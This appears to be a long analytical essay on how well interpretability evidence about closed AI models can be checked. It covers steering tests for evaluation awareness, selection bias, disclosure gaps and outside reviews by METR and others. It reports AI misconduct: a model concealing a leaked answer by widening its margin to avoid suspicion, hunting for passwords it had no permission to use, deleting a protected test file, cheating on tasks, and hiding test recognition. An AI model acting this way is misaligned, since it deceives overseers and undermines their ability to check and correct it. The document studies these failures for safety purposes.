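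Some of Anthropic's internal findings have firmer support. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes calculated that an answer was 24 and then kept writing 48. An attribution graph traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem, which suggested that the model had memorised the answer. The training records, which were independent of the graph, showed that Anthropic had mistakenly rewarded 48.

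### What could go wrong with the steering test

The steering test estimates how often the model would misbehave if it didn't recognise a test, which nobody can observe directly. The estimate is right if the subtracted direction represents that recognition, and subtracting it removes all of that recognition without changing anything else that affects behaviour. The estimate is too low if some recognition remains, as in the blackmail test, and too high if the subtraction also weakens the model's general caution.

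The label "Testing vs. Conversation" may be inaccurate, because three other directions that supposedly meant the same thing had much smaller effects. The direction could represent something extra, such as the idea of a simulation or a formal situation. But it also reduced explicit mentions of testing the most, as one would expect if the label were right and the other three directions had captured the concept poorly.

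Anthropic points out that Claude may recognise misuse partly by noticing that a situation looks staged, in real use as well as in tests. If someone asks for a poison recipe and says it is for a school play, a model that notices how contrived the story sounds should refuse, whether or not anyone is testing it. Steering that removes this scepticism would make the model more gullible and reveal little about how it treats real users. The results in the table fit this explanation fairly well, because cooperation with misuse rose while blackmail, which doesn't depend on believing a user's story, stayed near zero.

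The random controls rule out the possibility that steering of this strength makes the model misbehave regardless of direction, but steering along directions related to caution could still have side effects. Anthropic found such side effects in early versions of Mythos Preview. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect.

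The same experiments show that a feature's label can poorly predict what steering will do. In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for passwords that it had no permission to use. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at the time. Subtracting the feature reduced the searching, because the model didn't consider searching and did the task by ordinary means. Adding it also reduced the searching, because the model began to refuse. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the act and its badness.

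A closer control for Opus 4.6 would be a direction for distrust of a user for reasons unrelated to testing. If subtracting it raised cooperation with misuse as much as subtracting "Testing vs. Conversation" did, the original result would reflect caution in general. Anyone could run this comparison on an open-weight model that recognises tests, but only Anthropic could run it on Opus 4.6.

### Counting unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview

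For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to measure how often the model recognised a test without mentioning it. The verbalizer described one activation for each of the model's turns, on the colon after "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its coming answer. A grader then looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the descriptions and, separately, in what the model wrote. The team first removed conversations that openly mentioned testing. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page that summarises the card, gives the breakdown of the turns in which the model showed awareness:

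| Signs of evaluation awareness in a turn of the automated audit | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Only in the activations | 6.5% |
| Only in the text | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

By this measure, someone who read only the text would have missed about 86% of the turns with awareness (6.5 of 7.6 percentage points). Ambiguous turns outnumber clear ones, so the total could be anywhere from 7.6% to 17%.

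In its summary of the card, Anthropic gives a different figure, with private awareness in about 29% of transcripts. It considers this low enough that, together with other evidence, it has "a reasonably comprehensive understanding" of the model's behaviour in unusual cases. The two figures are compatible because a longer conversation has more chances to be flagged. If each turn independently had a 6.5% chance, about 29% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one flagged turn (1 − 0.935⁵).

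But the 29% seems to count separate conversations, not whole investigations. One audit investigation can contain several conversations that the model sees independently, and 71.3% of those conversations showed no unspoken awareness, while a majority of full investigations showed some. Anthropic says part of the higher rate may come from later "debrief" conversations that discuss the evaluation more openly, which is a fair reason to prefer the smaller unit. Still, "more than half of investigations" would have sounded much more worrying than "29% of transcripts", and outsiders can't recount either figure.

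As a useful control, Anthropic ran the verbalizer on 465 transcripts of its own staff using Claude for coding. The verbalizer reported awareness of being tested in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, so it doesn't report this everywhere. But coding sessions are low-stakes, unlike an audit in which a customer of an illegal online shop tries to buy enriched uranium. There, the subject matter alone could again be prompting the verbalizer's reports. Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes real conversations. Its probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

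The steering test again produced moderately more misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The team ran the test on an early version of the model with a slightly different set of scenarios, so the result supports the claim about the released model only if later training changed little.

Anthropic also included a steered audit among the roughly dozen checks it ran in a 24-hour window before letting staff use an early Mythos Preview as an agent. It found no coherent misaligned goals and went ahead. It discovered the most worrying incidents only later, while monitoring staff use. In one, the model saw an answer it had been told not to look up, submitted it, and widened the answer's margin of error to avoid suspicion.

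Interpretability was more useful for examining these incidents afterwards. When the model covered up its use of the leaked answer, features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model internally represented the act as deceptive. In this case the argument didn't depend on the features, because the model had already written in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". In other cases the text was ambiguous and the argument relied more on interpretability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* repeats the finding about concealment features, so outside policy work already includes a result that only Anthropic can check.

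Interpretability tools sometimes give conflicting results. When Mythos Preview deleted a test file it was not allowed to modify, the verbalizer described thoughts about a grader on about 10% of tokens, but the team found no SAE feature for a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected the SAE was too small to have learned the feature.

### Would the safety argument stand without it?

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 contains an explicit safety argument. It concludes that the risk of the model sabotaging an organisation in a way that leads to catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". Much of the argument is about whether the model has dangerous coherent misaligned goals, meaning goals that it would pursue across many situations while hiding them. Anthropic makes three claims about this:

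1. Models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have such goals.
2. Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The assessment drew on simulated scenarios, "interpretability investigations", monitoring of pilot use and external testing.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this assessment.

A fourth claim is that the model has limited ability to carry out long plans or to reason without writing its reasoning down. This supports the argument that Anthropic's safeguards would stop the model. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the report.

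Interpretability also has a small part in the other two claims about goals. Under the first, Anthropic says it is further reassured by the "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models. Exploratory interpretability investigations are one of seven topics under the third. Anthropic does not think any one claim is sufficient. It has kept the section on exploratory investigations in a later risk report.

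Anthropic gives the interpretability evidence a minor role, so the overall conclusion would probably stand without it. A clean result from a weak tool should matter little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the other evidence leaves a 2% chance that the model has hidden goals. If the tools miss such goals 80% of the time and give a clean result for 95% of harmless models, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.7%. If they missed such goals only 10% of the time, it would lower the chance to 0.2%.

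Removing the interpretability evidence would most weaken Anthropic's reply to the objection that Opus 4.6 behaved well because it recognised the tests. Upstox, the news site of an Indian brokerage, quotes a passage on evaluation awareness in which Anthropic cites better testing, its "complementary use of interpretability tools" and the model's behaviour in pilot use. Without the tools, the reply would depend mostly on the pilot use, where there is no test to recognise. The pilot use may be the stronger evidence anyway, since monitoring of real use uncovered Mythos Preview's worst behaviour.

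### How much weight should it get?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) for relying much more on interpretability. Developers train models without designing their inner workings, so they can't rule out deception by reading the design. A capable model could also pass behavioural tests while hiding something. Amodei therefore wants something like a brain scan that would find problems independently of the training methods meant to prevent them. He set 2027 as Anthropic's target for reliably detecting most model problems, but worried that AI might advance faster than the tools.

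The best evidence for his view is the change in Sonnet 4.5's score from 0% to 8%, which no one would have predicted from reading its answers. The case depends on the tools becoming reliable in time. The CHIVE results don't suggest that they are close, because no tool improved on reading the conversation.

Neel Nanda argued the opposite about reliability a few weeks after Amodei's essay, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He cites the gaps in dictionaries, the weakness of a clean result as evidence, and the shortage of genuine examples of deceptive models to calibrate against. He still recommends the research as one layer of defence among several. If behavioural tests missed 20% of dangerous models and internal checks missed 70%, the two together would miss 14%, provided their misses were unrelated. Under that condition, even a poor tool is worth having, as long as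 a developer doesn't treat it as the deciding evidence.

In December 2025 Nanda and his colleagues at DeepMind turned this into a research programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They propose trying simple methods first and judging each method by whether it helps with a measurable task related to safety. They cite the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as an example because it needed only a subtraction and a partial understanding of the model. But better results on a task can stop being progress towards the goal it stands for. A larger rise in misbehaviour under steering doesn't necessarily mean a better estimate of real behaviour, since steering that made a model reckless would produce an even larger rise.

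Others would give little weight to evidence that outsiders cannot check, however good the method. Michaelov and colleagues' doubts about research on closed models lend some support to this view. The developer chooses the directions, the strength, the model version and the unit of counting, and it wants to sell the model. A safety argument is also meant to persuade people outside the company, who would have to take the central measurements on trust. On this view, a system card should make its case with tests that others can repeat and treat internal findings as leads for further testing.

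It seems right for outsiders to withhold trust from reassuring results, such as the clean inspection of Opus 4.6's features, until someone has confirmed them. But they can reasonably act sooner on findings that count against the developer's own model, for example by trusting behavioural scores less. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing features for concealment in Mythos Preview, or from reporting that most of the model's awareness of being tested never appeared in its text. Publishing unflattering findings also makes a company's flattering ones more credible, though the warnings are not evidence that the reassurances are accurate.

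## What do published reports leave out?

Outsiders see a developer's findings only after its researchers have chosen which prompts to try, which features to show, what to call them, how strongly to steer the model and which studies to publish. Even honest researchers make these choices, and any of them can make a method look better than it is.

### Where selection enters

Researchers tend to begin with prompts they already understand, so they can tell whether the analysis worked. The published Haiku graphs come from the quarter or so of prompts on which the method worked well. A reader who has seen a dozen good graphs has little idea how well the method would work on another prompt.

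A paper shows perhaps a few dozen features out of millions, and those with clear meanings make better figures. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet team partly guarded against this bias toward clear examples by drawing 100 features at random for one comparison, but it chose the Golden Gate Bridge feature for its simple label.

A feature's label depends on what the person reading its top texts expects. Someone studying a question about Dallas will notice Texas in those texts first. Lindsey's team put a feature for law and government in Texas into its Texas group. The feature may well belong there, but someone who hadn't seen the question might have labeled it "state legislation".

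Researchers also choose how to measure success. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that scoring an experiment by probabilities instead of the raw scores behind them can change which parts of a network look important. They also describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study showed that both explanations were partly right and that the methods used had made them impossible to compare. If only one company's team had been able to look inside that network, the team's explanation would probably have gone unchallenged.

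Researchers rarely write a paper about a search that finds nothing. According to Lan and colleagues, negative results and failed replications often end up in forum posts, chat servers and social media threads, where they are easily lost. A company may never share its negative results publicly at all.

### A coincidence among 12 million latents

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent stands for nothing in particular, but that the 20 texts on which it is most active all happen to mention betrayal. Let the chance of this be p = one in a million. For a latent that researchers had picked in advance, the pattern would be excellent evidence for the label "betrayal". If they look through N latents, the chance that at least one shows the pattern by accident is

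1 − (1 − p)^N

| Latents searched | Expected coincidences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 12 million | 12 | 99.999% |

Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has roughly 12 million live latents. The printed example would look the same in every row of the table, so readers need to know N.

Readers also need to know roughly how many latents are genuine. If 100 latents in the dictionary really stand for betrayal, 112 will show the pattern and 89% of those will be genuine. If only one does, 13 will show the pattern, and each has a 1 in 13 chance of being the genuine one.

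Testing the chosen latent on fresh texts solves most of the problem. The chance that any of the 12 coincidental latents would show the pattern again is about 12 in a million. The Golden Gate Bridge latent passed such a test when it responded to the bridge in other languages and in photographs. In its persona study, OpenAI reported that it started with 2.1 million latents, steered with 1,000 of them, and narrowed those to ten, so readers can judge how much searching led to the result.

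Picking the best result from many settings inflates success rates too. Suppose a model's true success rate is 15% at each of 20 combinations of layer and steering strength, and researchers run 50 trials on each. The best combination will show a success rate of about 25% on average. Opus 4.1's 20% success rate at reporting injected concepts also came from the best of many settings.

### What developers disclose

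The main studies of closed models all came with something that outsiders can use.

| Study | Problems the developer reported | What outsiders can run or browse | What they can't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs | Up to 35% of the variance missing; most of the largest dictionary dead | Browser of latents with example texts | The SAEs |
| GPT-4 SAEs | Many random activations fit no clear concept | Training code, GPT-2 SAEs, browser for 0.4% of the GPT-4 latents | GPT-4's activations |
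| Haiku circuits | Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts | Interactive graphs, library for open models | The failed prompts, new graphs of Haiku |
| GPT-4o personas | Some steered answers incoherent | Datasets, test questions, grading instructions | GPT-4o's activations |
| Claude NLAs | False details in descriptions; one behaviour that did not recur on the public API | Training code, NLAs for open models | Claude's activations |

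Being able to run the code makes a large difference to what a reader can judge. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had human experts and an AI evaluator check 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. When the evaluator could run the code, it agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time. When it could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement averaged about 45%, and the evaluator tended to fail work that the experts had passed.

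More than 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure. Many failures were mundane, such as missing software packages, and most of the projects came from AI agents, so the figure can't be applied to Anthropic's or OpenAI's papers. But one case shows how selection can be hidden in a report. An agent reported a score of 0.66 for a circuit it had found, but reruns gave 0.72. Bai and colleagues discovered that the agent had scored the circuit on only a subset of its examples.

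Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) independently scores AI developers' transparency on a list of yes-or-no indicators, the first 18 of which concern training data. In CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* from December 2025, Anthropic meets three of those 18. The company earned points for describing how it acquires data, naming its web crawler and telling users when it may train on their chats. It declined to disclose the size of its training set, calling the information proprietary. DeepLearning.AI's news summary *Behold Mythos!* also lists the training data of Mythos 5 as undisclosed, along with its parameter count, architecture and training methods.

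None of those 18 indicators covers research on a model's internals, but the missing data still affects that research. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept's frequency in text predicts whether it gets its own latent, and outsiders can't estimate that frequency for Claude. The points also reward disclosure more than good practice. For example, a developer can earn the point on pay and protections for data workers by stating that it doesn't know what they are.

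### Who benefits from the picture

In the Substack essay *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, haleymoller argues that the people with the deepest access to a model often work for the firm that sells it, and that they have the strongest reason to show that people can understand, govern and trust it. The essay starts from the "Try Claude" button at the top of Anthropic's post on emotion concepts in Sonnet 4.5. haleymoller doesn't accuse the researchers of fabrication, but argues that bias enters through emphasis, tone and the choice of questions, and that explaining a mechanism in a paper also encourages the public to trust whoever found it.

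One of haleymoller's examples is Anthropic's work on sleeper agents, models that behave well until a trigger sets off a hidden behaviour. Anthropic first showed that ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour, then published probes that could detect it. haleymoller concedes that a sound research programme would also proceed in this order, so the order proves little.

Outsiders can check what a report emphasizes more easily than what it leaves out, and Anthropic's summaries of Claude Haiku's rhymes and of unspoken test awareness in Mythos Preview favor the company.

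Anthropic and DeepMind also publish results that embarrass them. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview covered up a leaked answer, and DeepMind reported tests in which its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) performed worse than simple probes. By the time of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low, citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

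Anthropic also publishes corrections. A day after releasing the Mythos Preview system card, it removed a quotation that it had attributed to that model but that came from Opus 4.6. The transcripts are private, so readers had little chance of spotting the mistake.

This record makes outright concealment less likely, but it can't show that a firm publishes bad results as readily as good ones, because outsiders don't know how many of each it has. Some alarming results also help the firm, since a danger that only insiders can detect makes the insiders look indispensable. The most convincing disclosures are those that damage a product the firm is selling at the time, as the disclosure of the Mythos Preview cover-up did.

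### An outside analysis of one system card

In 2026 the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two are versions of one underlying model, and Fable 5 has the stricter safeguards. The centre compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the model.

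According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some headline results depend on Anthropic's internal test software, proprietary evaluation methods or large computing budgets, and others on settings that the public API doesn't offer. These results concern only what the model writes, so Anthropic could remove most of the obstacles without releasing the model's weights, which it could not do for its interpretability results.

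When Simula published its analysis, outsiders couldn't run any tests on the models. A US export-control directive had barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic had responded by shutting them down for everyone.

Simula's sharpest criticism is about results that got worse. Anthropic announced at launch that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to Opus 4.8's. But the card includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Both can be true, because Anthropic's figure summarises many kinds of behaviour and the institute tested only one. Simula considers this the clearest case of Anthropic presenting the model as better than the evidence shows.

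Simula's summary doesn't give the rates behind "seven times", and a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would matter less than one from 10% to 70%. It also says that Anthropic reported the regressions quietly, which seems unfair in at least one case. In the card's opening summary, Anthropic acknowledges regressions in how the model responds to users who discuss suicide and self-harm.

Simula also objected to a background safeguard that lowered the model's performance on advanced tasks without notifying users. This would spoil behavioural tests of the model's internals, because testers would unknowingly be studying a weakened system. Anthropic later changed what seems to be the same safeguard, which covered the development of frontier language models, so that it switches to an Opus model instead.

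Much of what Simula criticised is common across the industry. It found similar limits in the OpenAI and Google cards, and found that the documentation for GPT-5.5 had become worse in comparable ways. Anthropic gave more information than either company about how its model compares with competitors and about test questions that had leaked into its training data, though it no longer disclosed some details about the leaks.

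### Standards that nobody has to follow

Researchers have proposed several remedies. Michaelov and colleagues end their paper with a checklist for authors and reviewers:

1. Do the main results depend on the model behaving, or working internally, the same way again?
2. If so, does the paper identify the exact system, and can others still get hold of it?
3. Does the paper give enough information about the model to support its kind of claim?

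The checklist treats "Haiku planned this rhyme" differently from "Claude plans its rhymes." The first claims only that something happened once, so the answer to the opening question is no and the other questions don't apply. Lindsey and colleagues could defend much of their work this way, since they present their cases as showing that certain mechanisms exist. "Claude plans its rhymes" attributes a general ability to Claude, so the answer is yes, and the claim fails the availability test because Anthropic has retired Haiku 3.5. Safety arguments in system cards are always general, because they concern how a model will behave after release.

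Another remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers write down their rules before seeing any results. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) used it to repeat a study in which GPT-6 Astra had read the weights of small neural networks as text and worked out what the networks did. The original study made one to four attempts on most tasks, and had no stated grading rules and no controls. Before the first model call of each experiment, Kundu fixed the criteria for a correct answer, the number of attempts and the budget, and then reported every attempt.

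Kundu gave the task to Claude Opus 5.5, which correctly identified all ten untrained networks as untrained. Asked which language a text network had learned from, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, though only one of the three networks had learned from English. A report covering only that network would have shown five correct answers out of five, when the full score was five out of 15. The ten experiments cost $83.38 in API calls, so expense is not a good reason to skip pre-registration. Although Kundu had Claude investigate small networks that anyone could train, a developer could also pre-register tests of its own model by publishing the pass marks beforehand.

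In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi notes that the biology results in a later Anthropic system card had risen without reaching the company's next threshold, and that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have reached it. Publishing pass marks would also address this complaint.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers to state the assumptions behind causal claims. In one experiment they cite, researchers changed a direction that supposedly represented a concept, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. Changing a direction at right angles to it had the same effect, so the experiment didn't identify the cause. Lin and Liu propose that authors say whether a claim is causal, explain why the experiment supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and say what would change if an assumption failed.

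Lin and Liu checked ten papers against this standard, and none had a section on its assumptions. They marked "Scaling Monosemanticity" as having no test that could have proved its assumptions wrong. This seems harsh, since Templeton and colleagues compared three dictionary sizes and reported that features split as the dictionary grew, which is evidence on whether the features are basic units. One person marked all ten papers, which were hand-picked. Lin and Liu also had two people mark 30 papers, but only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so those results can't show what the main texts leave out.

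Lan and colleagues suggest more general rules, such as testing on random samples, reporting negative cases and checking that the method fails on a random model. They want a public platform where researchers can post critiques and failed replications at any time and gradually turn them into guidelines. They warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

None of these standards is in force across the field. Michaelov and colleagues know of only one policy on closed models at any research venue, and it only tells reviewers for a group of language-technology conferences not to demand closed models as baselines. Lan and colleagues write that the field has no widely accepted and consistently enforced approach. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, still lists cherry-picking as a problem and standard reporting practices as a need.

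### A checklist for a claim about a closed model

| Ask | Because |
|---|---|
| How many latents, prompts and settings did the researchers search? | Among 12 million latents, a one-in-a-million coincidence is almost certain |
| Did they test the chosen example on fresh data? | The best of 20 settings can show 25% when the true rate is 15% |
| How often did the method fail, and can readers see the failures? | The Haiku graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and the failed ones are private |
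| Did they set the pass mark before the test? | Anthropic didn't make clear what biology result would have crossed its next threshold |
| Did they include cases where the right answer is different? | Claude answered "English" for every text network |
| Is the claim about one run or about the model in general? | Only a one-off claim can do without a model that others can check |
| Could a different cause have produced the same effect? | A direction at right angles to the intended one changed the behaviour just as much |
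| Can outsiders run the code, at least on an open model? | Reruns exposed a score that an agent had computed on a subset of its examples |
| Can outsiders still use the same version of the model? | Anthropic has retired Haiku 3.5 and changed a safeguard in Fable 5 after release |
| Does the summary match the detailed results? | "Low" misalignment appeared alongside a sevenfold rise on one safety test |
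| Would the developer have published the opposite result? | Outsiders don't know how many unfavourable results stay private |

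## What have reviewers with special access checked?

Reviewers with access to a developer's internal records can learn things that readers of its published reports can't, such as how many searches failed or what the company cut from a report. Developers have given a few outsiders this access under confidentiality agreements. The best-documented case is METR, a nonprofit that has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and describes in its reviews what material it received.

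### METR's first review at Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) deals with Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Work began in August 2025 and ended with publication on October 28. Anthropic gave a small METR team these documents:

- the draft report, both complete and with the redactions planned for the public version
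- a draft critique of the report by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team
- samples of data from the alignment tests in the Claude 4 system card
- the internal evidence behind its ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed a key threshold for autonomy

METR's team could question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. It also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning. To check the answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR had interviewed one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's, but one interview can't rule out much. If one employee in ten knew of a problem, a randomly chosen interviewee would not know of it 90% of the time, and there would be a 12% chance that none of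 twenty interviewees knew.

METR's questions led Anthropic to correct one mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction matters because a model under such pressure may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. Readers of the public report could hardly have spotted the error.

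METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was with Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought recognising a test, or not mentioning a bad motive, might be simple enough for the model to do without writing anything down.

Interpretability is supposed to help with this problem, but METR's review does not assess features, probes or steering. Its closest comment is on the auditing game, in which teams found a planted objective. METR thought Anthropic might be overstating that result, because auditors with the training data could be expected to find such a broad and surprising behaviour, and because the result is little evidence about whether they would find subtle or rare ones.

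### What METR made of the Opus 4.6 argument

Interpretability is part of the evidence in the risk report that Anthropic wrote for Opus 4.6. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), dated March, Anthropic supplied the five passages it had redacted, another draft critique by its stress-testing team, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR thought the redactions were reasonable, though it would have published some of the information in one of them. It rated Anthropic's four main claims as follows:

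| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Yes |
| The assessment, including interpretability, found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
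| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Yes |

The claim in the second row is only that Anthropic looked and found nothing. That would be true even if its interpretability tools were useless, so it isn't an endorsement of the interpretability work. The third claim depends on whether the assessment would have found hidden goals, and METR was uncertain about that.

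METR does not discuss interpretability in this review except where it repeats Anthropic's wording. It lists no activations, SAE features or steering code among the materials it received. As far as its account shows, it reviewed Anthropic's argument but did not check the internal measurements.

METR was uncertain mainly because of evaluation awareness: it expected models to recognise Anthropic's staged scenarios as artificial. It wanted a deeper study of how often this happens and how it changes behaviour. Anthropic had already published its steering tests on this question in the system card, which METR used as a source. METR does not say whether it found those tests unconvincing or was judging only the argument in the risk report.

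METR also gathered its own behavioural evidence. While measuring how long a task each model can complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it did not look for cheating in exactly the same way for both models. Anthropic also told METR privately that an experiment on secretly completing side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability. METR took this as a small sign that other experiments in the report might have undetected problems. One could reasonably suspect the same of the steering tests, which nobody outside Anthropic has examined.

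METR (2026) published two versions of this review because Anthropic revised its report after reading the first. METR recommends the earlier version, which contains its assessment of Anthropic's original argument. The later version omits two significant issues and six minor ones that appear in the earlier one.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed a section of another Anthropic report. The section covered the risk that Opus 4.6, or a less capable Claude, could automate research and development. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low. The evidence relied on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

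METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's safety conclusion about Opus 4.6 if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had reported Opus 4.6 automating an important field since its release. The dispute wasn't about interpretability, but it shows that a reviewer can accept a safety conclusion without validating the developer's evidence for it.

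### Reviewing DeepMind from the outside

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argues that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It says a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests show Gemini lacks these.

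*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people examined this argument with very little help from the company, working about one day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified the meaning of the main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft.

The reviewers found serious problems, including counterexamples to DeepMind's assumption that ordinary oversight stops all but the stealthiest people from causing severe harm. In one, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, with no stealth involved. Their other main example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012, is weaker because they had defined severe financial harm as losses above $1 billion. Both cases were accidents, so they show that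 harmful changes can get past ordinary controls, but not that a scheming model could exploit this.

Barrett and colleagues could not determine whether "the AI model" included its tools and long-term memory, which Google staff would use it, or whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy the model. METR could ask Anthropic questions like these, and the answers sometimes changed its rating.

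Outsiders can find a bad inference in a published argument, but they need special access to find a wrong measurement, and most interpretability evidence consists of measurements. For example, a careful reader can question whether a direction in a model's activations represents evaluation awareness, but can't discover that somebody computed it from the wrong layer.

### Has any outsider worked with a closed model's activations?

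Reviewers with special access have apparently not checked any interpretability results on closed models, at least in published work. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access, which includes full activations and gradients, on a closed model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported on how Claude and GPT models behave in its tests, and reviewers at METR have worked from documents, interviews and the models' behaviour.

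In May 2026 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* that evaluators need more access to models' internals. The paper starts with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary API customers can't edit a model's reasoning, but the experiment didn't require access to the model's activations.

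That method can't detect awareness that never appears in the text. As evidence of such awareness, Apollo Research cites Anthropic's measurements, including the verbalizer results for Mythos Preview. Its case for independent access to activations therefore relies partly on findings that no independent researcher has checked. The case could still be right, since doubts about those findings are also a reason to let someone check them. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, because evaluating models is its business.

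Apollo makes three main requests:

1. Evaluators should receive, at a minimum, the raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools, and intermediate activations.
2. If a developer steers its model to suppress evaluation awareness during tests, outside evaluators should get a version they can steer in the same way.
3. Outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer shows that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

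With a version that offers only Anthropic's chosen directions, an outsider could repeat the steering test on Opus 4.6 but could not check what "Testing vs. Conversation" represents. Comparing it with other directions, such as one for general distrust, requires access to activations as well as the ability to steer. The first request therefore matters more than the second for checking interpretability claims.

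### Levels of access and their costs

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outside evaluators (AL1 to AL3), each adding to the one before. They match these levels to terms in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

| Level | Main access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Term in the EU Code |
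|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, raw chain of thought, versions with fewer safeguards | Mostly minimal, such as the system prompt and broad topics in the training data | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling | More detail, such as the methods behind internal tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with custom objectives | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

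Testing the claims about Claude's internals requires AL3. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already provide AL2. They suggest AL3 when a model shows a large jump in ability, when a release decision depends on the evaluation, or when technical tools can protect the company's secrets.

Charnock and colleagues describe several drawbacks of giving evaluators special access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or misuse a version of the model that has no safeguards. Someone who evaluates several companies' models could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The developer also has to assign staff to set up and supervise access, and a longer review may delay a release. If the developer keeps training the model during the review, the evaluators may test a version that is never released. Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle most of these problems with measures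 that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, supervised document rooms and confidentiality agreements.

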